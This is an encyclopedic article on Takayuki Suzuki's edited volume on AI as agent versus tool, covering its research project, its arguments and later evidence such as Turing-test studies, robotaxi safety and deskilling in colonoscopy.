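# "How Should We Deal with Artificial Intelligence?" (人工知能とどうつきあうか), edited by Takayuki Suzuki

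## The book, its contributors and the research project behind it

*How Should We Deal with Artificial Intelligence?* (人工知能とどうつきあうか) is a Japanese collection of philosophical essays on the place artificial intelligence should have in human life. Takayuki Suzuki, a philosopher of mind at the University of Tokyo, edited the volume, and Keiso Shobo published it in July 2023 with the subtitle "Thinking from Philosophy". Japan's National Diet Library catalogues it as a 230-page book for general readers, with an index, priced at 3,200 yen.

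In his introduction, Suzuki asks what kind of tool AI is, and how a society should use it, if people regard it as adding to their abilities and not as an agent that could take a person's place. He lists questions that a survey of AI ethics would cover (who answers for a self-driving car's accident, biased hiring algorithms, networks whose outputs nobody can explain, lost jobs, superintelligence), but writes that the book's purpose is not to discuss them. Some of those questions are practical and immediate and others are distant and theoretical, and he wants to address something in between.

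### Contents and contributors

The first part of the book is titled "AI as a tool: theoretical considerations" and opens with a chapter by Suzuki. The next two chapters in the library's listing are by Takashi Shibata and Masaaki Imaizumi. Most of the people involved in the book came from a research project that Suzuki led from October 2018 to March 2022 with money from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funding body. In the project's final report, *人と情報テクノロジーの共生のための人工知能の哲学 2.0 の構築* (early 2022), Suzuki named the members who were to contribute to the book. The table compares that plan with the chapters in the library's record and gives each member's post in 2022.

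| Contributor | Post in 2022 | Role in the project | Chapter in the library's record, or place in the 2022 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takayuki Suzuki | University of Tokyo, arts and sciences | Project leader | Introduction; chapter 1, "Two views of AI: AI as an agent and AI as a tool" |
| Takashi Shibata | Hokkai-Gakuen University, humanities | Extended mind group | Chapter 2, "AI versus IA" |
| Masaaki Imaizumi | Not in the project | None | Chapter 3, "AI and the understanding of phenomena" |
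| Koji Tachibana | Chiba University, humanities | Leader, virtue group | Planned contributor |
| Ryo Uehara | Kansai University, informatics | Virtue group | Planned contributor |
| Masayoshi Someya | Takachiho University, human sciences | Leader, extended mind group | Planned contributor |
| Shigeru Wesugi | Waseda University, science and engineering | Extended mind group | Planned contributor |
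| Eisuke Nakazawa | University of Tokyo, medicine | Extended mind group | Planned contributor |

A plan made more than a year before publication is weaker evidence than a contents page, and Imaizumi's presence shows that the line-up did change, but there is still a good deal of continuity. In November 2020, Suzuki organised a panel called "Artificial Intelligence as a Tool" at a conference on the philosophy of technology. He spoke on "Two Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence", Shibata compared AI with IA (intelligence amplification, the aim of building machines that strengthen human thinking), and Wesugi and Tachibana gave the other papers. The book's first two chapters have nearly the same titles as Suzuki's and Shibata's talks.

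Suzuki (born 1973) did his doctoral work at the University of Tokyo, where he is now a professor. He came to AI from the philosophy of mind. His 2015 book, *If We Are Collections of Atoms, Why Do We Feel Pain and Sadness?*, also from Keiso Shobo, is about consciousness, in particular how a purely physical thing could have experiences. His introduction to the 2023 volume deals instead with what AI systems can do and what people want from them, and does not discuss consciousness.

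### Three booms

Suzuki reaches the book's question through the history of AI research. In his account, the field has gone through three booms, and the resulting systems are rather different from what its founders set out to build.

The first AI boom began with the 1956 Dartmouth conference in the United States, which gave the field its name. Researchers then hoped to implement general thinking on a digital computer. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's General Problem Solver attracted a lot of attention because it could carry out deductions and solve various puzzles. But it could only solve problems framed as a search guided by heuristics (rules of thumb for deciding which options to try). A person had to frame each problem that way first, which was a fair share of the work of solving it.

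According to a preface that Keiso Shobo (2024) posted for a later book on the philosophy of AI, Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important mathematical theorem, and compose music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs. By 1968 none of this was close. In 1972, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded in *What Computers Can't Do* that the field could expect hardly any further important advances, but this forecast also turned out to be wrong.

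After the General Problem Solver, researchers built programs for narrower domains. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU moved coloured blocks on command in a simulated "microworld" and answered questions about them. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's knowledge of one field. It used test data from patients with suspected blood infections to identify the infection and the drugs that would help. Systems of this kind drove the second boom, in the 1970s and 1980s. The boom faded when researchers tried to move from the microworld to the real world and found that an agent there would need countless pieces of common sense, which somebody would have to write down one by one. In the abstract of his talk *Updating Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence in the Age of Deep Learning*, Suzuki attributes this failure to the fact that programmers find it extremely hard to identify the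 rules and features a difficult task requires.

In the third boom, programmers no longer had to overcome this difficulty themselves, because machine learning, which spread from the 1990s, lets a computer learn from data. Neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain, turn a pattern of activity in an input layer into a pattern in an output layer. They had shown promise in the 1980s, but computers then could simulate only small ones. Machine learning and neural networks came together around 2010, helped by faster machines, the mass of training data on the internet and better methods for training large networks. In 2012 a deep network (one with many layers) won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2017 the program AlphaGo beat the world's top Go player.

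Nobody fully understood why deep networks worked so well. Mathematicians had long known that a network with a single intermediate layer, if the layer is wide enough, can approximate any function as closely as one likes, so it is not obvious what additional layers contribute. By the usual reasoning about statistical models, networks this complex should also fit their training examples too closely and do badly on new ones, but they mostly do not. Suzuki concludes that the limits of deep networks will remain unclear as long as their principles do. He refers the reader to chapter 3, by Imaizumi, for an explanation of how deep networks work and the research on this theory.

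Suzuki thinks deep learning has not achieved the field's original goal, because the high-performing AI of the time was task-specific and lacked general intelligence. He uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to deal with many kinds of task, as an animal does when it uses the same intelligence to perceive, decide and move. He admits in a footnote that "autonomous intelligence" might be a better term, since most animals can neither calculate nor use language and so are hardly all-purpose, but he keeps to the common usage. The book starts from his judgement that AI is task-specific, which he published in mid-2023. That judgement fits an image classifier or a Go program much better than it fits current language-model agents, which write, program and operate other software.

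### "Philosophy of AI 2.0"

The project that led to the volume started from the same observation five years earlier. Its funder, JST, lists its official English title as *Constructing Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence 2.0 for the Coexistence of Human Being with Information Technology*. "Version 1.0" was the debate during the second AI boom, when philosophers argued at length about what computers could never do. That debate faded with its problems unsolved when AI research stalled. Suzuki complains in the final report that by the time the field revived, people were discussing either the law of self-driving cars or superintelligence. Few were asking what obstacles in principle stood in the way of general AI, or which kinds of AI were feasible soon and what a society could do with them.

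Two questions were to guide the work: whether AI can have virtue, and how AI might help people cultivate it. Virtue here means the trained ability to see a situation correctly, feel appropriately and act accordingly. Suzuki thought the builders of general AI are trying to produce more or less this ability. His group was responsible for the new philosophical framework. Tachibana and Uehara worked on virtue. Someya led Shibata, Wesugi and Nakazawa in a group on the extended mind, the view that thinking can take place partly outside the brain, in tools and surroundings.

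The group spent much of its effort learning the subject. From April 2019 the members read a Japanese textbook on deep learning together, then Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of AI, then an introduction to causal inference by Judea Pearl and colleagues. They interviewed people who had taken part in the debates of the second boom, among them the philosophers Masao Kurosaki and Shun Tsuchiya and the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara. They also interviewed researchers active at the time of the project, such as the roboticist Tetsuya Ogata and Yoichiro Miyake of the games company Square Enix. Many of the AI researchers told them that general AI was still a long way off. The group learned from the reading that the public was wrong to equate AI with deep learning, since the field's methods and aims were far more varied. It also learned that no good scheme existed for classifying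 them, and did not manage to produce one. Suzuki acknowledges in the report that this work went slowly, as the group had trouble finding AI researchers to lecture to them and had to rely on the reading groups.

Two books were planned to present the results to a wider public: this collection and an introduction to the philosophy of AI by Suzuki alone. Keiso Shobo approved both in January 2022 for publication in spring 2023. The collection came out a few months late.

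### Two old problems

Suzuki reduces the philosophical arguments up to the second AI boom to two problems, one about meaning and one about relevance. This reduction was the main thing the project took from the older literature.

John Searle's Chinese room is a well-known thought experiment about meaning, in which a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and carries on a conversation without understanding a word. Suzuki passes over it fairly quickly. It assumes that formal rules could produce natural conversation, and many philosophers reject Searle's conclusion that real understanding requires the biology of a brain. Suzuki thinks the real issue is what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the **symbol grounding problem**, the question of how words or symbols get their meaning from the things they stand for. A person can pick up an apple and eat it, but a system that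 doesn't interact with the world in such ways has only definitions of words in terms of other words, and it is doubtful whether these could ever add up to knowing what "apple" means.

Deep learning makes this harder to judge. Networks trained on images develop representations of things like dogs and cats in their deeper layers without being given definitions. Translation systems work well with internal representations that stand between two languages, and they do not always rely much on single words. This may mean that understanding needs no grounding, or that translation needs less understanding than everyone had assumed. Suzuki leaves both readings open, which seems right, since success at translating is consistent with either. The report is less cautious in treating natural everyday conversation as something AI still found difficult, an example that went out of date within the year, when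 ChatGPT appeared.

The problem about relevance, called the **frame problem**, is how a system can attend to what matters in a situation and ignore the rest. Suzuki's example is a self-driving car at a green light, which should go unless an ambulance is coming from the right. Such exceptions are endless, so no list of explicit rules seems able to cover them all.

Moral philosophers have often held that virtue is uncodifiable, meaning that no set of explicit rules captures it and people learn it from cases. Others have held the same of beauty and rationality. One reason is that context matters. A use of colour that makes one painting beautiful may spoil another with a different subject, so nobody can work out the beauty of the whole by adding up the merits of its parts. If uncodifiability is only this dependence on context, a deep network might handle it, because it can approximate very complicated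 interactions among parts. Alternatively, a system might judge a painting by comparing it with the most similar paintings already judged. Suzuki offers both ideas with reservations. Rational decision mixes logic, economy and morality, so a model that works for paintings may not work for it. People also revise their standards when they meet a new work or a new case, so there may be no fixed right answer for a machine to learn.

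Both problems are connected to having a body. The apple-eater in Harnad's example has one, and Dreyfus argued that people acquire their unwritten common sense by using their bodies to act in the world. But Suzuki notes that philosophers have never explained concretely how having a body solves either problem, or shown that it is indispensable.

### The funder's verdict

JST's post-project evaluation, *研究開発プロジェクト事後評価報告書* (2022), concludes that the project obtained results, but limited ones. The evaluation panel held hearings in February 2022 and finalised the report that August. The panel considered the project's aims entirely sound. It credited the project with stimulating discussion of AI among Japanese philosophers and with showing that people without technical training could gain a working understanding of the field if they studied it in the right order.

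The panel mostly criticized the project's output. The project had not hired the postdoctoral researcher it had planned for, and much of its effort had gone into philosophers teaching themselves about AI. The concept map and the chart of human–AI relations that Suzuki had promised were not ready in time. There was little exchange with engineers or the public, partly because of the pandemic, and the panel thought lay readers would find the website difficult. Two of the panel's advisers, Matsubara and the philosopher Yukihiro Nobuhara, were not outsiders, as the final report also names them among those who had lent the project their expertise.

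JST's panel evaluated the project eleven months before the book came out and knew the book only as a plan, so it did not assess the essays. One of its criticisms is still relevant to them. The panel wrote that the project had sorted the existing problems carefully but that it saw no new ones, and it asked for questions that only philosophers would raise. By then it had already read about the distinction between AI that substitutes for human intelligence and AI that complements it, and had listed this among the project's results. Suzuki later built the book on that distinction.

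## Artificial intelligence as an agent and as a tool

In the book's introduction, Suzuki offers two ways to judge the progress of AI research. In the first, the field set out to build something with the general, autonomous intelligence of a person and has not succeeded, so existing systems are incomplete versions of real AI. In the second, the field has in practice pursued a different goal from its founders' and has already reached it.

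Each judgement depends on a view of what AI is for. Suzuki calls the first view **AI as agent** (主体としての人工知能), or AI as substitute. People who hold it expect AI to become general and autonomous enough to replace a whole person, which has been the field's ultimate goal since the beginning. People who hold the second view, **AI as tool** (道具としての人工知能), or AI as complement, expect AI to improve and extend their own abilities, as fire, cars and mobile phones do. Suzuki asks readers to distinguish clearly between the two views, and thinks the tool view is especially important "for now" (当面は).

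### Full replacement, partial replacement and complement

In the project's final report of 2022, Suzuki further divides AI as substitute into full replacement, which would do everything a human mind does, and partial replacement, which takes over one part of it. Full replacement was the ultimate goal, but researchers had built only partial replacements. His examples are self-driving cars and systems that diagnose from medical images.

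A complement leaves the task with the person and improves how they do it. Suzuki's main example is the manager of a supermarket chain, who decides which goods to sell at which time of year and at what price. Managers used to rely on personal experience or a small set of figures. With purchase data from every branch, they can now plan sales store by store. Suzuki compares this analysis to a telescope or a microscope. He also imagines a "nudge agent", a program that would list all the options in a decision and help a person imagine the consequences of each.

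The three-way division handles some cases better than the contrast in the introduction. In the report, a self-driving car is a partial replacement, but it is not obvious which of the introduction's two views covers it. The car can only drive, so it is far too narrow to stand in for a person, and it removes the driver instead of extending the driver's abilities. One job can also combine the categories. In medicine, Suzuki would have AI read the scans while a doctor chooses the treatment with the patient's wishes in mind.

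### The case for putting tools first

The argument starts from the premises that existing AI is task-specific and that no clear route leads from it to general intelligence. Suzuki (2021), in *The Philosophical Significance of Deep Learning*, notes that people often call deep learning the key to general AI, but objects that existing networks are specialised and that it isn't clear how to build a general system from them.

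In the final report, Suzuki supports this with a comparison to evolution. Evolution favored breadth over excellence at any single task in animal intelligence, and gradually improved both. An engineer who wanted to copy this would build a simple autonomous agent and make it more complex step by step. AI developers have mostly started with systems that beat people at one task, and would have to widen these systems' range or combine several of them. Natural intelligence did not develop this way, so nature offers no evidence that this approach works. He argues only that nobody should take its success for granted, not that it is impossible.

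The third premise is that useful tools do not need such a route. In the abstract of his 2020 talk for the panel *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool*, Suzuki writes that a tool does not have to be general or autonomous, or to solve a problem the way people do. A program that reads scans well is useful even if nobody can develop it into something broader. It may even outperform a radiologist because it works differently.

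Suzuki also argues that limited resources make a specialised AI more useful than a general one. Animals have bounded rationality, meaning that they find the best answer their limited memory and time allow, which is often not the ideal one. Computers also have limited speed and memory. He infers that a general AI would fall far short of the ideal on each task, and so would not differ much from a person, while a specialised system could come close to the ideal on its one task.

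This step is weaker than the others. Limited resources force a choice between breadth and quality on a machine of a given size, but it doesn't follow that a general system can only reach human-level quality. A developer with far more computing power, or better methods, can have more of both. So the argument favours specialised systems only while general ones are mediocre or too expensive, which depends on the state of the technology.

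From these premises, Suzuki concludes that research on AI as a complement will be more fruitful, at least in the short term, and is socially more important. The premises support the first claim fairly well but do little to support the second, since something can be hard to build and still worth having. Suzuki gives a separate reason for the second claim in the slides of another talk, *Transparency in AI* (2021). People reason poorly, work slowly, forget, get tired and have cognitive biases, and he observes that AI performs well in exactly these areas. If so, a person and a machine with different strengths should achieve more together than either would alone.

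### What to hand over

Suzuki thinks the part of human intelligence that AI replaces matters as much as how well AI performs. In his account, specialised systems can match or beat people at tasks whose conditions and goal can be stated precisely, such as shogi (Japanese chess). The less precisely these can be stated, the more likely a system is to run into the frame problem. He is therefore wary of handing over to AI abilities that resemble virtue, including the ability to choose a medical treatment.

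Suzuki thinks a deep network could learn how colour and subject interact in a painting. If so, a machine with enough examples might learn a judgement that nobody can put into rules, and the fact that such abilities can't be codified is a poor guide to what people should keep for themselves. Whether new cases will resemble the old ones seems more important. A system that rates a painting by its nearest neighbours has little to go on when a painter does something new, and Suzuki notes that this is when people revise their standards.

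### Errors unlike human errors

A system that works differently from people will probably also make different mistakes. The standard illustration is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a badly wrong answer. A network may identify an animal correctly in one photograph and call it something absurd in an almost identical one. Suzuki thinks similar errors remain possible whenever a specialised system relies on a mechanism unlike ours, however good its results are.

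Researchers have responded with explainable AI, methods for showing people why a system gave a particular output. Suzuki expects these methods to have limits because, if a network's processing is very different from human thought, explanations that are easier to follow may be less accurate about what the network does. For example, a bank customer could receive a clear, reasonable explanation for a refused loan that misdescribes how the program made the decision.

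Suzuki's slides give the example of a chess program that checks how seven pieces have stood in relation to one another over the last twenty moves. A programmer could understand the mechanism in principle, but couldn't predict the program's response in practice or say what the pattern means. Networks aren't wholly opaque, in his view, since engineers know the general learning procedure and can sometimes identify the feature a network responds to. He sees a trade-off between transparency and performance, and asks when, why and how far people should insist on transparency, given that they accept drugs and other people's decisions without a full explanation. That seems the right comparison, although a patient who takes a poorly understood drug can rely on clinical trials with similar patients. Adversarial examples make it harder to know which cases are similar for a network.

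### Conversation and driving

In early 2022, Suzuki gave two examples of what AI still could not do well. One was everyday conversation natural enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. AI systems now pass the test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested systems given suitable instructions for playing a human. With three of the systems, judges did no better than chance at identifying the person, and in some cases did worse. Jones and Bergen first circulated the work in 2025, two years after the book came out.

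That study used English-speaking judges in the United States and elaborate instructions written by the researchers. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried the test in Finnish, which gives a model much less text to learn from and whose everyday speech differs markedly from the formal language. They let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions, and registered in advance their prediction that the judges would identify it. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is small, and the model was given the length of the human's answer, which may have helped it. But the result went against the researchers' prediction, and makes it hard to attribute the earlier result to the use of English.

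Part of the explanation is that many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. Segersven and Henttonen counted 23 rounds in which a judge gave this as a reason, and the judge was right in only two.

The claim about conversation no longer holds by the standard that Suzuki himself chose. That does not settle whether the systems understand what they write, and Jones and Bergen themselves question how well the test measures intelligence. Having a body may also still make some difference. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

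Suzuki's other example of a task that AI might not easily take over was driving, because of endless exceptions like the ambulance at a green light. Waymo, an American company, now runs driverless taxis. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that they give more than half a million rides a week. In more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

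On 11 November 2026, however, California barred these cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

A road that police have closed is much the same kind of exception as the ambulance, because something unusual overrides what a driver would normally do. Suzuki was right about where trouble would arise. But the crash figures show that a company can replace drivers and reduce injuries without first solving the problem of exceptions in general. An average is not enough for judging a partial replacement, since a car can be much safer than a person over millions of miles and still do something at a roadblock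 that very few people would do.

### Is AI still task-specific?

The larger problem with the argument is its first premise. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

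A single system that can complete two-fifths of such projects to a professional standard is not task-specific the way a Go program is. It also falls short of general intelligence in Suzuki's sense, which includes perceiving and acting in the world as an animal does. The index covers only work that people can do remotely at a computer, and the system still fails at most of it. The leading systems of 2026 therefore fall between his two categories.

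Developers also got there by something like the route that Suzuki considered unproven. They first train a language model on one narrow task, predicting the next piece of a text, but doing this well across a very large and varied body of writing requires some skill at almost everything. Discussing complements in the final report, Suzuki says that people will need good interfaces to neural networks, and he mentions the transformer, a network design from machine translation, as a way of turning ordinary language into a form that a network can handle. This looks odd in hindsight, because developers went on to build the general-purpose language models themselves out of transformers.

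### Suzuki's position after 2023

Suzuki's own introduction to the philosophy of AI followed in 2024, when ChatGPT was already in the news every day. Dreyfus had asked why the field was failing, and Suzuki returns to his question at a time when it was advancing faster than people had expected. Many of them thought general AI was only a matter of time, and Suzuki asks whether they are right.

Suzuki gives a more definite answer in the abstract of his talk on deep learning and language models. He accepts that machine learning has overcome the old difficulty of writing down rules and features, but argues that it works only for tasks that are not open-ended and have large amounts of training data. This is a better claim than the one in the 2023 introduction because it limits the kind of task AI can do rather than the number of tasks, so a system that does thousands of different things does not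 count against it.

The recent evidence on this claim is mixed. The freelance results count against the word "only", because a client's brief usually leaves a fair amount open. The closed freeway supports the claim, because such scenes are rare and no two are quite alike. Suzuki also asks whether and how anyone could build humanlike AI without a massive process of trial and error. A high score doesn't answer that, because it measures what a system can do, not how much practice it needed.

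Suzuki is more tentative in the abstract for a 2025 workshop. In it, he proposes to examine what has become of the questions from the second boom and whether current AI raises interesting new ones, but he doesn't say what he expects to find.

### Which aim to pursue

The later evidence shows that an estimate of what AI could do was wrong, which removes most of the reason for saying "for now". While general AI was out of reach, people could prefer tools simply because tools were all they could get. Developers now sell systems that can do a large part of a person's job, so anyone who still prefers tools has to argue that they are better for people.

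In the final report, Suzuki calls for "value-driven" development. Engineers take a goal as given and look for a system that achieves it, but somebody has to ask which goals are worth setting. The answer depends on what kind of society and life people want. More ability isn't always an improvement. A nudge agent that lays out every option in detail might give a person so much information that they make a worse decision. This objection applies to complements as much as to substitutes, so it can't by itself show that complements are the better aim.

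The distinction between agents and tools also still applies, but to how a system is used rather than to what kind of machine it is. Suzuki wrote that a tool need not be general or autonomous, but this does not rule out tools that are. A lawyer can ask a general system to look for weaknesses in an argument, or can have the same system write the whole brief and then sign it unread. Only the first use makes the system a complement in Suzuki's sense.

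Asa Ito (2023), who works on aesthetics at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed replacing the question "tool or human?" with "tool and human" in *AI時代の自律と依存* ("Autonomy and Dependence in the Age of AI"), a talk to the philosophy committee of the Science Council of Japan. She argued that AI is a tool to the extent that people control it and resembles another person to the extent that it exceeds their control. She compared AI to livestock and cultivated plants, which people feed and breed but whose illnesses and deaths they do not fully control.

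Suzuki could reply that his distinction is about what people want from AI, while Ito's point is about how AI behaves once they have it. The two are compatible, but Ito's point limits what anyone can achieve by treating AI as a tool. A farmer who regards a cow purely as a means of producing milk still has to deal with it when it falls ill or breaks through a fence.

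## How tools change their users: extension, skill and virtue

Suzuki compares AI used as a tool to fire, cars and telescopes. The comparison suggests that a tool adds to its users' abilities but otherwise leaves them unchanged, which several of his fellow contributors doubted. They asked how using a machine for years affects people's skills, habits and character. The main sources for their views are talks and papers from 2019 to 2022 and Suzuki's summaries for the project's funder, so the views in their book chapters may differ.

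### Amplification and replacement

Chapter 2, by Takashi Shibata, is titled "AI versus IA" in the National Diet Library's record. Intelligence amplification (IA), which aims to strengthen human thinking, looks like an early form of the tool view. Shibata was not sure that choosing IA over AI settles much. Suzuki's annual report for 2020 lists a paper by Shibata with almost the same title and the subtitle "the real issue hidden in the dispute". According to the project's final report, the issue is that people who decide to regard a machine as an amplifier still have to ask whether it amplifies anything.

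Shibata had given a reason for doubt at a debate in March 2019. He said that people who discuss artefacts tend to speak of "extension" and "substitution" together, and to assume in advance that substitution brings extension. For example, they say that a calculator has extended someone's ability to calculate because it does the person's sums. But they have only observed that the machine now does the sums. Showing that the person has become better at anything, such as planning a budget, requires separate evidence.

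In a 2013 book on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, Shibata distinguished three meanings of "extension". An artefact may take over the work of a natural organ. It may become part of the user's body, as a white cane does for a blind person who has mastered it. Or it may be a projection of an organ that reveals a hidden mechanism. *Analysing and Solving the Reduced-Ability and Excessive-Use Dilemmas in Technology Use* (Wesugi, 2019) summarises this classification and puts Vannevar Bush and Douglas Engelbart, two American pioneers of using computers to aid thought, under the first meaning. If that is right, some of the best-known advocates of amplification were describing a kind of replacement.

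This makes Suzuki's distinction between substitutes and complements harder to draw. His clear example of a complement is the data from every branch that a supermarket manager uses to plan sales. The data extend what the manager can see, but they also replace an estimate that managers used to make from experience, and someone who starts the job with the data may never acquire that experience.

### The person and the machine together

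Masayoshi Someya, who led the group on the extended mind, argued in 2019 that philosophers of AI should examine how people's intelligence and experience change as they use the technology, and stop looking for a difference in principle between human and artificial intelligence. His reason, given in a talk in Granada later that year, was that human thinking is already a hybrid because it relies on things outside the head. He concluded that philosophers should study the combination of a person and an intelligent machine.

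For example, someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper stores the intermediate results there, and most people can't do the multiplication without the paper. So it is rather arbitrary to say that the ability belongs to the brain alone.

In a 2021 essay on bodily skill, Someya also argued that learning a movement is neither linking inputs to outputs nor acquiring a general scheme for converting one into the other. A neural network learns more or less by adjusting such a conversion, so if he is right, a network that matches a skilled person's results may have learned something different from what the person learned.

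The group found an example of the hybrid in shogi. In August 2020, Akinori Kubo, an anthropologist at Hitotsubashi University, gave the group a lecture on how working with shogi software changes professional players. Its title, "How are hybrids forgotten?", suggests that players who come to think of the software as a mere tool stop noticing its influence on them. The group concluded that such changes are not all improvements, and that extending an ability can also close off possibilities.

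Jiro Kokuryo, the Keio University professor who headed the funding programme, went further than Someya. He wrote that people need not choose between keeping every final decision and handing decisions to machines, because human and machine can form a new subject together. Suzuki's term for AI as agent contains the same word for "subject", 主体, but Kokuryo applies it to human and machine together rather than to the machine alone.

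Treating a person and a machine as a unit helps find changes that comparing them would miss, but it doesn't show which changes are welcome. A player may play better than ever with software but worse without it, and someone still has to decide how much the loss of unaided skill matters.

### Wesugi's two dilemmas

In his 2019 paper on this problem, Shigeru Wesugi, an engineer at Waseda University, starts from a story in Plato's *Phaedrus*. The inventor Theuth presents writing to Thamus, king of Egypt, and promises that it will improve people's memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that it will make them forgetful, because they will write things down instead of memorising them, and complacent, because they will mistake what they have read for knowledge of their own.

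Shibata pointed out that Theuth assumes people will always have the written text at hand, while Thamus assumes they sometimes won't. Whether writing helps or harms memory therefore depends on whether people can keep using it without interruption.

Wesugi models this by representing an ability as a series of levels from A₁ to Aₙ, with higher numbers for harder tasks. A technology takes over the top *i* levels and adds *j* new ones above them. Suppose that a reciter can memorise speeches up to level 10, and that writing takes over the top three levels and adds four. With a text, the reciter can now manage level 14. Without it, the reciter can reach only level 7, three levels lower than before writing arrived. Wesugi calls this the dilemma of **reduced ability**. People can keep their natural skill by refusing the technology, or accept the technology and risk losing the skill.

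The second dilemma is **excessive use**, and it develops from Thamus's complaint about complacency. Over a long period, the reciter's own abilities change and merge with what the text provides, until the reciter no longer notices the difference and regards the whole as personal ability. Wesugi thinks that people who no longer notice a technology tend to use too much of it. His modern examples are email, which is convenient but increases the workload, and energy-saving lamps, which people install in so many places that they save less energy than expected, or none. The lamps fit the theory badly, since a shop owner can install more of them simply because they are cheap to run, without regarding their efficiency as a personal ability.

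The obvious remedies for reduced ability and excessive use work against each other. Society can make reduced ability harmless by making the technology available everywhere, and city cooks who can't light a wood fire manage well with gas. But wide availability encourages excessive use, which Wesugi recommends limiting, for example by charging by the minute or having parents restrict a child's phone. He also doesn't think constant supply solves the first dilemma, because it only hides the loss of ability. After several large disasters in Japan cut off gas, electricity and oil, people in the affected areas depended heavily on outside help.

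His own team tried a third approach and built devices that help only a little. One is a lifting aid with a brake that takes up to 20 kilograms off the heaviest load and leaves the rest to the worker's muscles. Another relieves the thighs at the moments of greatest strain on the way down a mountain. A designer could apply the same idea to software by having a program step in only on the hardest cases. The analogy may not hold, because taking away the greatest load protects a back from injury, while the hardest cases are probably the ones from which a doctor or a programmer learns most.

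Wesugi was not very worried about how often the first dilemma occurs. He wrote that few technologies definitely reduce their users' ability in practice, since makers redesign or withdraw the ones that do. He also left medical technology out of his study, reasoning that the law already regulates it.

### Lost skill in medicine

Medicine is the main example of cooperation between people and AI in Suzuki's final report. AI would read the images and a doctor would decide on the treatment with the patient, because people can respond flexibly when nobody can state the goal precisely.

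The group planned to observe how doctors use AI, but the pandemic prevented the fieldwork. The group also scheduled a seminar on medical AI for February 2022. Eisuke Nakazawa, who teaches in the University of Tokyo's medical school, was to write for the book, but the plan doesn't give his subject. During the project he lectured on the ethical, legal and social issues of brain science, and ran a public workshop on AI and well-being with two other members. The proposed division of labour therefore rests on a general argument about what people and machines are good at, which leaves out how using AI might change doctors.

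*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) later measured this at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot polyps during the examination. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

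That is a large drop for experienced doctors over a short time, but there are reasons to be careful with it. The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI or never see it. The centres also did many more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the program on, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before. Either the program made up for only part of a loss of skill, or something else about the second period lowered the figures. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

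If the effect is real, it counts against Wesugi's view that such losses are rare, and it is also a problem for Suzuki. The doctors still guided the instrument and looked at the screen while a program helped them, which makes the program a complement in Suzuki's sense, so keeping a person in the task may not be enough to preserve the skill. Doctors would get even less practice under his division of labour, where AI reads the images, yet they are the people best placed to notice when the program makes a mistake that no human would make.

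### Virtue with a machine's help

Machines might instead make people better. Koji Tachibana, who led the project's group on virtue, asked in a 2019 talk whether moral ability gained through AI counts as human virtue. The question is difficult because a person may start to behave well only by following a program's good instructions.

The final report sets out three conditions for calling the result a virtue. The person must understand and be able to explain the reasons for their judgments and actions, and must be able to adapt the new ability to different situations. The ability must also be reasonably consistent with other virtues they acquired in traditional ways. For example, a manager who tends to overlook distress in others might use a program that points it out. If the manager can only say "the program told me to ask", the first condition is not met. If the manager later notices a worried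 client in a setting the program never covered, and can explain why it seemed right to ask, the first two are met. The third would not be met if the new concern for people's feelings led the manager to lie to them.

Asking for reasons is consistent with the claim that no set of rules can capture virtue, because a person can explain one decision without having a rule for every other decision.

A bigger gap is that none of these conditions requires the virtue to last without the machine. The case of Wesugi's reciter suggests this as the natural test. But on Someya's view, thinking normally includes tools, so a virtue might include them too. Still, people usually expect someone of good character to remain kind when a device stops working.

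The report adds safeguards for putting such technology into use:

- Developers disclose the learning process and its goal, at least to some extent.
- People take part by consent and not under compulsion.
- There is some way to undo the ability that they acquire.
- The content respects other ethical outlooks, such as those based on duty or utility, and allows for a diversity of values.

Ordinary moral education would fail some of these rules. Parents don't ask a small child for informed consent to learning honesty, and they have no way to remove it later. Stricter rules for a program still make sense, because a company or government could use one program to shape millions of people in the same way.

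Suzuki's report suggests that repeated experience in AI-assisted virtual reality might help people develop virtues, but warns that the same training could teach soldiers to attack without hesitation. Training a fully informed volunteer this way would meet the requirements of disclosure and consent. The training is wrong because of its aim, so ruling it out requires a judgement about its content, or about how the new readiness to attack fits with the soldier's compassion.

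In Granada, Tachibana also examined a proposal by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers for a Socratic form of moral training, in contrast to Aristotle's. A Socratic assistant questions people about their reasons, whereas Aristotle thought that people become good through practice and habit. Such an assistant would meet the first condition well. It seems less suited to helping people feel the right thing, which is also part of virtue, since a person can defend an act of kindness well and still feel nothing.

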